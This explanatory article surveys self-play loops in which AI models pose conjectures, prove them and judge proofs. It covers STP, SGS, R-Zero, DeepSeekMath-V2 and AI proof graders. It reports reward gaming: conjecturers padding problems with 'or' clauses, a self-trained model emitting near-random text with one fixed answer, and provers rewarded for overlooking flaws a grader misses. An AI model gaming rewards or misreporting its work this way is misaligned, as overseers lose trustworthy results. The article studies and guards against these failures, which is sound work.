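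Over 48 rounds in Lean, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, and it still proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The previous best result, from the standard method, was 13.2%. No method could reach 100%, because many of the target statements are false as written. Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved ones by hand and judged 13 of them unprovable, from which they estimate that the best possible score is between 38.7% and 68.5%. The conjectures also helped on miniF2F, a test of high-school mathematics, where a final model trained with proofs of the conjectures solved 61.2% of the problems, against 58.3% for one trained without them.

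### More theorems, or more of the same

A loop can prove more theorems every round and still cover only a narrow range of them. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows how this can happen in a mathematical model of loops like STP. The model treats all theorems as points in a network and links two theorems if every prover would have nearly the same pass rate on both. Its basic conjecturer takes a theorem and moves to a random neighbour.

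Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can handle grows exponentially with the number of rounds, given some assumptions about how provers learn and how well connected the network of theorems is. The main condition on the network is that at least a fixed fraction of the links from any finite set of theorems lead out of that set. But the result only concerns the number of theorems, so a prover could satisfy it by proving longer and longer sums.

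Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, which counts the theorems within $\tau$ steps of something the prover can prove:

$$K_\tau = \{\,x' : \text{some theorem } x \text{ with pass rate at least } p \text{ is within } \tau \text{ steps of } x'\,\}.$$

Suppose one prover knows six theorems in a single tight cluster and another knows three in each of two clusters. $K_1$ is likely to be larger for the second prover, because its theorems have fewer neighbours in common. Chen and Li also describe a conjecturer that favours a more spread-out choice of neighbours. It needs a list of each theorem's neighbours. They assume a program can compute this list efficiently, which is a strong assumption for real mathematics.

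### Adding a judge of quality

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, by a team that includes Dong and Ma, tackles the problem with its third role, the Guide. Its method, SGS, starts from a fixed set of target problems. For each one that the prover has not solved, the conjecturer writes a simpler problem that should help with it. The prover makes eight attempts at every problem, and the Guide, a language model, scores the conjecturer's problems for quality. The conjecturer's reward is a product:

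$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

If $s$ is the pass rate, then $R_{\text{solve}} = 1 - s$, except that it is 0 if the prover never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. The Guide rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and gives 1 for redundancy if the problem has unnecessary assumptions. Its score is

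$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big),$$

or 0 whenever the complexity is 3 or 4. The highest possible score is 8.

Here are two invented problems, neither among the easiest 30%:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in eight attempts | 1 | 4 |
| $R_{\text{solve}}$ | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Relevance, complexity, redundancy | 2, 2, 1 | 4, 0, 0 |
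| $R_{\text{guide}}$ | 2 | 7 |
| Reward | 1.75 | 3.5 |

On pass rate alone, the conjecturer would earn more for problem A. With the Guide, it earns twice as much for problem B.

### What happened without the Guide

The researchers tested SGS on 3,323 problems in Lean, using a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the Guide, the conjecturer learned to write problems with "or" in the conclusion. The share of such problems rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's.

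This is probably because adding an "or" can lower the pass rate without reducing it to zero. An extra "or" can never make a true statement false, whereas an extra "and" can. An invented example is the statement that, for every whole number $n$, either $n^2+n+1$ is a multiple of 5, or $n^3-n$ is a multiple of 6, or $n^2+3$ is a multiple of 4. The middle claim is always true, so the whole statement is true, but a prover that starts with one of the others will get stuck.

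Lean checked every proof that counted as a success, with or without the Guide, so the failure came from the choice of problems. Without the Guide, the conjecturer produced far more problems that the prover could train on, but the prover solved fewer of the targets. The same reward could also favour a vacuous theorem, which is true only because its assumptions contradict each other, if the prover found the contradiction only occasionally.

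With the Guide, the share of problems with "or" in their conclusions stayed close to the share among the targets. This is weak evidence that the Guide can recognise a good problem, because it was instructed to mark down such conclusions. The number of targets the prover solved is a better test. By that measure, the Guide helped throughout training, but not by much. The researchers estimate that the share of solved targets would eventually level off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 percentage points, and this difference, at 1.6 points, is only a little larger.

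Showing the conjecturer an unsolved target seems to have mattered more than the Guide. Without either, SGS did no better than ordinary training on the fixed problems. With the targets but no Guide, it kept most of its advantage. A conjecturer that saw the targets but never trained did worse than one that trained without a Guide, even though the latter's problems were degenerating. The one that never trained did worse because the prover soon mastered the kinds of problem that conjecturer could write.

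After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did with four attempts at each. That is impressive for a model that small, but it had trained on these problems and made about 1,600 attempts at each, so the result does not show that it is the better prover on new problems.

The reward can also fail because of the prover. With a training algorithm called CISPO, the prover's attempts at a problem became so alike that they tended to succeed or fail together. Pass rates then clustered at 0 and 1, where the conjecturer gets no reward, so the conjecturer stopped learning.

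### Measuring whether a conjecture is interesting

Researchers have tried to program a sense of what is worth exploring since Lenat's Automated Mathematician, or AM, which used hundreds of hand-written rules. AM modified short computer programs that people then interpreted as mathematical concepts. For instance, a program that tested whether two lists had the same length counted as the concept of equal numbers. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, criticised research built on impressive-looking programs with unclear theoretical content. Their example was AM, whose techniques they called "somewhat obscure". Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that AM's apparent promise "was not borne out".

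Some recent tests of quality check very little. In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 write 12,289 conjectures based on 40 files from Mathlib. They called a conjecture novel if Lean's search command `exact?` could not prove it from an existing theorem, and non-trivial if the automatic procedure `aesop` could not prove it. In total, 3,776 conjectures were well formed and passed both tests. Onda and colleagues point out that false statements such as `0 = 1` also pass, because they are well formed and neither command can prove them. Three of the theorems they list as proved state that the empty set belongs to one of the kinds of set they were studying.

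*LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (Wong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two commands in a search for successors to the Riemann hypothesis. All 20 candidates passed these Lean tests. The system also scores candidates for novelty and potential significance, but the tests do little to confirm those scores.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compares such measures with mathematicians' choices. One test pairs a theorem that Mathlib's contributors list as a main result of its file with an unlisted theorem from the same area, and checks how often a measure ranks the listed one higher. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which STP's filter also uses, does so 69% of the time, so the filter is a helpful but crude guide. A combination of many such features reaches 78%, a language model given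 only the statement reaches 76%, and the two together reach 81%.

Gangloff also had a language model write dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out. With the most trivial variants removed, the judge picked the real theorem 45% of the time, against 26% for random choice. This is worrying for loops, because a conjecturer that starts from good theorems can easily drift into dull variants of them, as in STP's claim about the remainder. The judge was a 2024 model, Qwen2.5-32B, and current models may do better.

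### When the judge comes from the same model

The Guide in SGS is a copy of the model that the conjecturer and prover started from, so it may share their blind spots. Suppose that this model can't tell a certain kind of artificial problem from a good one. If the conjecturer writes such a problem and the prover sometimes proves it, Lean accepts the proof and the Guide gives the problem a high score. Training then makes the conjecturer more likely to write problems of that kind. The error about what is worth proving would reinforce itself, even though every theorem proved is true.

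Some evidence suggests that models share a bias of this sort. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate contest problems and variants of them for interest and difficulty. The squared correlation between a person's interest and difficulty ratings, which is 1 if one exactly predicts the other, averaged 0.47. For reasoning models it was 0.9 or more. Noise may account for part of the gap, since each person rated a problem only once. Still, these models seem to treat "interesting" as nearly the same as "difficult".

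A Guide with that bias would be almost useless. If its score were proportional to difficulty, so that $R_{\text{guide}} = k(1-s)$, the reward would be $k(1-s)^2$. This ranks problems in the same order as $1-s$, the reward that led to the long "or" statements.

SGS avoided this partly because of help from outside the loop. The researchers did a long trial run, identified flaws in the problems it generated, and told the Guide to mark such problems down. They also fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 examples written by another model, GPT-4.1 mini, though mainly to teach it the right format. They added the rule against "or" after seeing the failure in the trial run, but the rule is blunt. Euclid's lemma, that a prime which divides $ab$ must divide $a$ or $b$, would probably lose two points for complexity, although it is one of the most useful facts in number theory.

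The Guide's average score started high and stayed high throughout training. This could mean that the problems remained good, or that the conjecturer had found bad problems that the Guide scored highly. The targets help to distinguish these cases, because they came from outside the loop and the prover solved more of them with the Guide than without it. A loop that chooses its own research questions has no such targets, so its judge's scores could stay high even if its theorems became worthless.

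One could test for shared blind spots by replacing the Guide with a model from a different family and having people rate the problems from the last rounds. The SGS experiments did not include this test. Mishra and colleagues found that a pool of four models, three from Mistral and one from OpenAI, matched the spread of human ratings better than any single model. Adding more models tended to worsen the match, probably because models from the same family are too similar.

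The SGS researchers expect that harder problems will need a Guide that learns during training. They suggest rewarding it for recognising problems that soon led the prover to solve a target. This would tie its judgment to something outside the loop, whereas training it on its own past scores would reinforce its mistakes.

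## What happens when the model judges its own proofs

The loops in the previous section relied on Lean to reject false proofs. Because Lean can't check prose, many systems that work in prose use the model itself as the judge. They either compare its answers with one another or have a model grade each proof.

### Majority voting

Comparing answers works for problems with a short final answer, such as a number. The model attempts the same problem many times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. Every attempt that ends in that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other attempt gets 0. This is often reasonable, because correct attempts reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach many different answers.

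Majority voting fails when the same wrong answer comes up more often than the right one. Suppose that 60% of a model's attempts at a problem end in the same wrong answer and 40% in the right one. The wrong answer then wins 68% of the time with 5 votes, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Harmony* that in such cases the right answer's chance of winning falls towards zero as the number of votes grows.

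Training on the winner makes this worse. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the error feeds itself:

1. A wrong but popular answer wins the vote and becomes the pseudo-label.
2. The attempts that reached it earn the reward, and the correct attempts earn nothing.
3. Training on these rewards makes the wrong answer more likely.
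4. In the next round, the wrong answer wins by more.

If each round doubled the odds of the winning answer, the wrong answer in the example would go from 60% of attempts to 75%, 86% and then 92%. A right answer that started at 60% would also reach 92%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows more generally that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. So voting helps on problems the model usually gets right and does harm on those where its most common answer is wrong.

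### How training on votes collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own votes, using 32 attempts per problem. When trained on two of the three problem collections, the model at its best did about as well on new tests as one trained on the true answers. When trained on the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, it kept pace at first, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then got much worse.

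As the model's test scores fell, the reward it gave itself rose sharply. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. No strategy earns more under this reward, because the vote is always unanimous when every attempt gives the same answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a subtler collapse, in which the reasoning stays largely intact but the model consistently ends with the same wrong answer.

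A few problems with known answers can show whether such a model is improving or collapsing, which the reward alone can't. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the training problems for this, which was enough to find a good point to stop training. They also tried taking all the pseudo-labels from a fixed copy of the original model, and training stayed stable and gave similar results. The labels still contained the original model's mistakes, but the majorities behind them couldn't grow from round to round because the votes never changed. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also held off the collapse.

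The last two remedies don't suit a loop that poses its own problems, because the loop is supposed to move on to harder problems, and the original model's votes become less reliable as problems get harder.

### When the loop also writes the questions

R-Zero, a system by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), is a loop of this kind. Its conjecturer and prover start as copies of the same model. The conjecturer writes questions, and the prover answers each one ten times. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers match the most common one, the conjecturer's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

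$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|.$$

The reward is highest when half the answers agree and zero when all of them do. The prover then trains on questions where three to seven of its ten answers match the pseudo-label. This keeps the questions challenging but also selects those on which the vote is least reliable.

The pseudo-labels got worse as the questions got harder. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% to 63% over three rounds. *AERO* (2026) found that the accuracy of majority-vote labels in its own loop dropped to 35% by the fifth and last round.

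Huang and colleagues also tried using one model for both roles. The test score in the table is an average over mathematics benchmarks. The original model's average was 42.6.

| Round | Correct labels, two models | Correct labels, one model | Test score, two models | Test score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 63.4% | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 46.6% | 48.4 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 32.6% | 49.1 | 45.6 |
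| 4 | 42.2% | 33.8% | 46.5 | 43.9 |

The single model labelled its questions less accurately in every round, and its test score began to fall after the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

However, wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. Two models' test scores were still rising in the third round, when more than half the labels were wrong. A much smaller model started to get worse when 71% of its labels were still correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors are probably not the main cause, and suspect that training a model only on its own output makes that output less varied and amplifies the model's biases.

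Bad questions are another cause. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to check samples of R-Zero's questions for ambiguity, missing conditions and contradictions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the questions that R-Zero selected for training, it was 27.6%. This is expected, because an ambiguous question splits the vote much as a hard one does.

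Li and colleagues then trained two copies of a model on 1,273 questions each. The sets differed only in 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired for one copy. The copy trained on the repaired questions scored 49.9 and the other 46.5. Before the loop began, they also taught a prover to reject invalid questions. After ten rounds, their system was 5.8 points above the original model, while R-Zero was 11.6 points below it. But the prover learned to recognize invalid questions from examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model outside the loop.

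### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Voting doesn't work directly on proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have nothing in common. A loop that writes proofs in prose needs a reviewer instead.

Suppose that 1% of a prover's lemmas are wrong, and that each review independently catches 80% of the errors. Then 0.2% of the lemmas are wrong and undetected after one review, and 0.008% after three. But if the reviewer shares half of the errors, like the referee in the earlier example with 100 proofs, the proportion of lemmas that are wrong and undetected after $k$ reviews is

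$$e\,\big(s + (1-s)(1-c)^k\big),$$

where $e = 1\%$ is the original error rate, $s = 0.5$ is the fraction of errors that the reviewer shares, and $c = 0.8$ is the chance of catching any other error. This gives 0.6% after one review and 0.504% after three, and it never falls below 0.5%. After three reviews, someone who assumed that the reviews were independent would underestimate the number of remaining errors by a factor of 63.

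These figures are illustrative. $s$ is difficult to measure because finding a shared mistake takes a judge who doesn't share it. Such a judge is also far more useful than another copy of the reviewer. If a different model could catch 80% of the shared errors, a single review by it would cut the 0.5% to 0.1%. But a different model might still miss the same errors, just as Whaples overlooked the same prime as Grunwald.

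### Training a model to grade proofs

Researchers can train a language model to find faults in proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score a sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They then trained a grader to list the faults in a proof and predict its score. If the mathematicians gave $s$ and the grader predicted $s'$, the grader's reward was $1-|s'-s|$.

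A grader could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons, so Shao and colleagues trained a second grader on experts' ratings of the first grader's reports. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. With its help, the reports' average quality, as measured by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. The second grader protects well against false alarms but offers little protection against faults that a report leaves out, because it reviews only the faults the report lists.

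The prover learned from the grader's scores. It had to write a proof and then grade its own work, and its reward, for answers in the right format, was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the grader's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is high if the score the prover gives its own proof matches the grader's and its reasons are sound. A prover that writes a fatally flawed proof can get a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as fatally flawed, but gets 0 if it rates the proof as perfect.

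But the reward favors honesty only about faults that the grader detects. Suppose the grader misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1. A prover that also calls the proof perfect can earn the full reward of 1, while a prover that reports the flaw and gives itself a 0 earns only 0.76. On such proofs, training would teach the prover to overlook the flaws that the grader misses.

Human scoring became slow as the proofs improved, so an automatic procedure replaced it in the last two rounds of training. The grader writes many reports on each proof. If the second grader confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults in any report, the proof counts as correct. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. Still, if the procedure misses the faults in a proof, the next grader learns from that proof as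 an example of a correct one.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. In these runs it kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate reviews or it ran out of rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so these results are good evidence that a trained grader can guide a prover on competition problems.

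This evidence is weaker for a loop that sets its own problems and has no outside examiner. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that when the models that set, solve and judge tasks learn together, they may adapt to one another while their performance by independent standards stagnates or declines.

### How often AI graders pass wrong proofs

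In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), three inexpensive models judged 1,000 olympiad proofs that people had already graded. Even among the proofs that all three models accepted, about 14.5% had failed human grading. The judges also had a correct proof and a marking scheme to work from, which a system judging proofs of its own new conjectures would not have. More expensive judges might not have helped much, since on a sample of 200 proofs, two of the three models agreed with the human decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

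The share of wrong proofs among those accepted also depends on how many were wrong to begin with. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If 50 of 100 proofs are correct, it accepts 45 correct proofs and 5 wrong ones, so 10% of what it accepts is wrong. If only 10 are correct, it accepts 9 correct proofs and 9 wrong ones, so half of what it accepts is wrong. A loop that rewards its conjecturer for statements the prover can barely prove will often produce mostly wrong proofs, so the judge would be much less useful there than a test on a balanced set of proofs suggests.

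Some errors may be particularly hard for models to detect. *GTBench* (2026) compared an AI judge with three human experts on proofs in graph theory. The judge's agreement with the experts was mostly moderate, and the experts did not always agree with each other much more. On one topic, however, the experts mainly found invented claims where the judge found a wrong method, which is consistent with the judge having trouble with subtle errors in definitions.

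### Claims about randomly chosen conjectures

Open conjectures, unlike competition problems, have no known solutions. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took 200 recent mathematics papers at random, picked one open conjecture from each and gave the conjectures to OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol went first, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried the conjectures that were left, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still remaining. Together the models claimed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A new instance of the model that made each claim then reviewed it, and 105 of the 125 claims (84%) passed.

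No expert checked the mathematics, so 84% is the share of claims that a model accepted when it checked them again, and the share that is correct could be quite different. Suppose all 20 rejections were justified. If the reviewers catch 80% of errors, there were 25 wrong claims, and 5 of them remain among the 105 accepted claims. If the reviewers make half of the same errors themselves and catch 80% of the rest, they catch only 40% overall, so there were 50 wrong claims and 30 of them were accepted.

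All 17 claims by GPT-6 Astra Pro passed review by a copy of the model. It may have made fewer mistakes, or its mistakes may have been harder for the copy to spot. Which of these happened can't be determined from the review, but an expert could tell by reading the 17 arguments.

Many of the counterexamples are probably easier to trust than the proofs, since they can often be checked with a short calculation. Of the first two models' counterexamples that passed review, about 60% were standard examples that a specialist would think to try. Some, such as a graph with a single point, refuted only the literal wording of a conjecture that was probably meant to exclude such cases.

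### Making the judge more independent

The easiest remedy is to have the model review a proof in a fresh context, without the conversation in which it wrote the proof. This helps because, as Shao and colleagues found, a model that wrote and graded a proof in the same answer tended to call it correct even if a separate grader could easily find flaws. Jenne and colleagues used fresh instances, as Danus does. But this would not have helped in the Lagrange example, where the referee was already a fresh copy.

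Rewording the problem goes a little further. Wang and colleagues have the model answer both the original question and a paraphrase, then choose the answer whose vote shares on the two have the highest harmonic mean, $2p_0p_1/(p_0+p_1)$. Suppose a wrong answer gets 60% of the votes on the original and 15% on the paraphrase, while the right answer gets 35% on both. Adding the shares would favour the wrong answer by 75 to 70, but the harmonic mean is higher for the right answer, at 0.35 against 0.24. This method came first in 28 of 30 test settings. It works on mistakes that depend on the wording, but the model that learned Lagrange's theorem backwards would make the same mistake under any wording.

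Grayzel's three judges unanimously passed many wrong proofs, even though they came from at least two developers and different models should miss fewer of the same errors. If each judge independently passed one wrong proof in five, all three would pass only one in 125. The judges therefore probably miss some of the same errors, although part of the result could come from borderline proofs, on which human graders might also disagree.

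Tools add evidence beyond a model's opinion. Liao and colleagues supplement majority voting with a judge model, a small language model that turns each attempt into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the attempt's answer, the attempt counts as several votes, and five worked well. Suppose 30 of 64 attempts give the same wrong answer and 12 give the right one. If the programs confirm 3 of the 30 and 10 of the 12, and each confirmed attempt counts as five votes, the right answer wins 52 votes to 42.

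They tested this on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training method | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| Majority vote | 15.8% |
| Majority vote with a judge but no code | 18.3% |
| Majority vote with a judge that runs code | 20.8% |

The gain from 15.8% to 20.8% is only one and a half problems out of 30, but it is unlikely to be luck, because the method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test that Liao and colleagues tried. When the trained model was its own judge, the score was 16.7%, even though it was much better at solving the problems than the outside judge. The outside judge was a coding model, so its advantage may simply have come from writing better programs. For two other models, the outside judge's advantage was only 0.2 points.

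The judge's verdicts were right only about 73% of the time, and ignoring unconfirmed attempts worked less well than giving them one vote each. A program also checks only what someone has told it to compute. For the false claim about the tetrahedron's rotations, a program confirming that 6 divides 12 would have supported the mistake.

Tools help more when they can check the whole answer. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, plain voting lowered a model's accuracy from 52% to 49%. Weighting the votes with a logic solver, which can test a complete solution, raised it to 79%.

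### Putting a formal verifier in the loop

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that writes programs. The conjecturer writes a formal specification, which might require a program's output to be the input list in sorted order. The prover writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification for every permitted input. A verifier called Verus checks the proof, and the prover trains only on solutions that Verus accepts.

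To test whether this check mattered, Wilf and colleagues also trained the prover on all of its solutions, including those the verifier rejected. They concluded that verification is essential to the loop's success. Verus sometimes rejects a correct program, which wastes a good example, but unlike a majority vote, it is designed never to accept a program that fails its specification.

The paper's largest reported gain, a 9.6-fold improvement, measures the benefit of posing new problems, not of verification. On a set of 78 programming problems, the loop solved 36.8% at the first attempt, against 3.8% for a model trained only on verified solutions to the fixed problems. That baseline was weak, since prompting without training solved 6.5%, and the loop did nearly six times as well as that.

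### Testing the judge with planted errors

One way to test a judge is to give it proofs with known mistakes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that should lower the grade by a chosen number of points. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

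A model can grade more accurately if it argues for each possible grade and then repeatedly judges those arguments. Ospanov and colleagues found that this reduced the grading error by 14% compared with the best earlier method. The method probably makes the model's verdicts less random, but it would not correct a mistake the model makes every time.

A loop could run the same kind of test continually by mixing flawed proofs in with the real ones and counting how many the judge accepts. If the judge catches all of $n$ planted errors, then with 95% confidence it misses less than about $3/n$ of errors of that kind. This bound is 5% for 60 planted errors and 1% for 300.

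The planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter, though. Ospanov and colleagues also had a language model plant errors, and in a sample of 50 proofs, its intended grades were within one point of the experts' grades 83% of the time. This makes large tests easy to build, but a model can only plant mistakes that it recognises as mistakes, so a test it writes for itself would tend to leave out the mistakes it can't recognise. Better sources of errors would be people, unrelated models, or false lemmas that the loop had accepted before someone refuted them.

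## How one error spreads to later results

A false lemma that the judge accepts does little harm if it is never used again, but a loop reuses the results it accepts. Later proofs may cite the lemma, the prover may use the lemma's proof as an example, or the system may train on it.

The Conjecturing-Proving Loop, a system by Kasaura and colleagues, does no training but puts its whole library of theorems and proofs into the prompts. The conjecturer uses the library to avoid repeating old theorems and to propose similar ones. The prover can cite the theorems as lemmas and learn from their proofs.

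Kasaura and colleagues tested how much the library helped with the theorem they had been hoping for, that the intersection of two P2 sets is again a P2 set. Five runs had found it, after 49 other theorems on average. o3 proved the theorem in 7 of 80 attempts with the library from one of those runs in its prompt, and in none of 80 without a library. Yet the proof they print doesn't cite any of the loop's earlier theorems, so the model seems to have picked up techniques from the proofs it read. A bad technique could spread the same way, with no citation to trace it by.

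Lean kept bad proofs out of this library, but a loop that works in English has no such filter. When Kasaura and colleagues gave o3 only the definitions and asked for an English proof of the theorem, it labeled the theorem false in all 16 attempts. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labeled it false ten times and wrote a wrong proof six times. The wrong proof they print reverses an inclusion between two sets. A loop that accepted o3's answer would have recorded that the overlap of two P2 sets need not be a P2 set, and later proofs could have relied on that.

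Errors are even harder to trace when they spread through training. Onda and colleagues used their generated conjectures to train a prover by reinforcement learning, and Dong and Ma's STP trains on its own proofs. Once a proof has changed a model's weights, nobody can list the later proofs it influenced. Training on a proof is fairly safe if Lean has checked it. But R-Zero has no such checker, and by the third round more than a third of its pseudo-labels were wrong.

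### The arithmetic of dependence

In the earlier example of repeated reviews, a reviewer that shared half of the prover's errors left about 0.5% of the lemmas wrong, however often it looked. That may seem low enough, but a proof that rests on 50 such lemmas is sound only if all 50 are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is $0.995^{50} \approx 0.78$, so there is a 22% chance that at least one lemma is wrong. For $n$ lemmas that each have a chance $p$ of being wrong, the risk is

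$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

To bring the risk for 50 lemmas down to 1%, $p$ would have to be about 0.02%, which is 25 times lower.

The 50 lemmas include those that the theorem cites only indirectly, and their number can grow quickly. Say every result cites three earlier ones, with no overlap:

| Layers of lemmas below the theorem | Lemmas it rests on | Chance that at least one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5% |
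| 2 | 12 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 39 | 18% |
| 4 | 120 | 45% |

A theorem can still be true when a lemma in its proof is false. When Voevodsky's key lemma turned out to be false, a weaker version was enough for every application. The 22% is therefore the chance that the proof needs repair, and the theorem is less likely than that to be false.

Errors can also share a cause. Suppose the 50 lemmas come in five batches of ten, and each batch has a 0.5% chance of being entirely wrong because all ten lemmas use the same bad step. The chance that at least one lemma is wrong falls to about 2.5%, but a bad step makes all ten lemmas in its batch wrong. The average number of wrong lemmas is 0.25 in both cases. A model with a blind spot tends to make errors in groups like this, so a long run of good results is weaker evidence of its reliability than it would be if its errors were independent.

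### Why one contradiction proves everything

In a formal library, the kernel has checked every lemma, so a proof that cites 50 lemmas is no riskier than a proof that cites one. The remaining risk is common to the whole library, because every theorem relies on the same kernel and most rely on the same few axioms.

But if someone adds an axiom that contradicts a theorem in the library, every statement becomes provable. Let $P$ be a statement that the library now both proves and disproves, and let $Q$ be any statement at all:

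1. $P$ is true, so "$P$ or $Q$" is true.
2. $P$ is false, so for "$P$ or $Q$" to be true, $Q$ must be true.

Lean accepts this as a one-line theorem:

```lean
theorem anything (P Q : Prop) (h : P) (h' : ¬P) : Q := absurd h h'
```

Here `h` is a proof of $P$, `h'` is a proof that $P$ is false, and `absurd` combines them into a proof of $Q$.

For example, someone might add the false converse of Lagrange's theorem to Lean as an axiom. This axiom implies that the 12 rotations of the tetrahedron have a subgroup with 6 elements, but the standard axioms prove that they don't. With that contradiction, the kernel would accept proofs of any open conjecture and of its negation. A false lemma whose proof is only `sorry` can have the same effect.

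Contradictions do less damage in written mathematics. For years the literature contained both Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem and Simpson's refutation of it, and nobody combined them to prove that 0 = 1. Mathematicians expect a proof to be relevant to its conclusion. Training that rewards a prover only for accepted proofs doesn't enforce this, so a prover that found a contradiction by accident could learn to use it to prove any statement.

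This would at least be easy to notice, because the pass rate would shoot up and unrelated theorems would have nearly identical proofs. A loop can also run its prover on the statement 0 = 1 from time to time. If the kernel accepts a proof, something is badly wrong. Failure to find a proof is only weak evidence that the library is consistent, since the prover may have missed a contradiction.

### OpenAI's release and the three withdrawn papers

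The best-documented case of an error spreading between AI-written papers comes from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, all written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted them into 372 groups of related results and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer write in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

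OpenAI set these problems for the model, so the case is evidence about what happens when AI-written results depend on one another, but not about conjectures that a model poses itself.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers related to the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Topologists describe a shape defined by polynomial equations by its classes, which record features such as its holes in each dimension. According to the conjecture, all classes of a certain type are algebraic, meaning one can build them from smaller shapes that are also defined by polynomial equations.

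The error was in "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", a paper on one family of classes on certain eight-dimensional shapes. The model took a sign to be +1 when it should have been −1, and a count that had to be zero for the argument to work was not zero. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the sign error invalidated an argument in the paper and also its construction, which two other papers relied on. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) lists the subjects of those two papers as Kuga–Satake correspondences, which link certain surfaces to shapes of the kind in the first paper, and the Hodge conjecture for products of K3 surfaces.

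None of the three papers had a Lean version. Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign, so the two dependent papers could not have used the result.

A wrong sign looks like an ordinary mistake rather than a self-confirming error, and OpenAI withdrew the papers within a day of making them public. But it still had to withdraw three papers, because two of them had used the construction before anyone caught the mistake.

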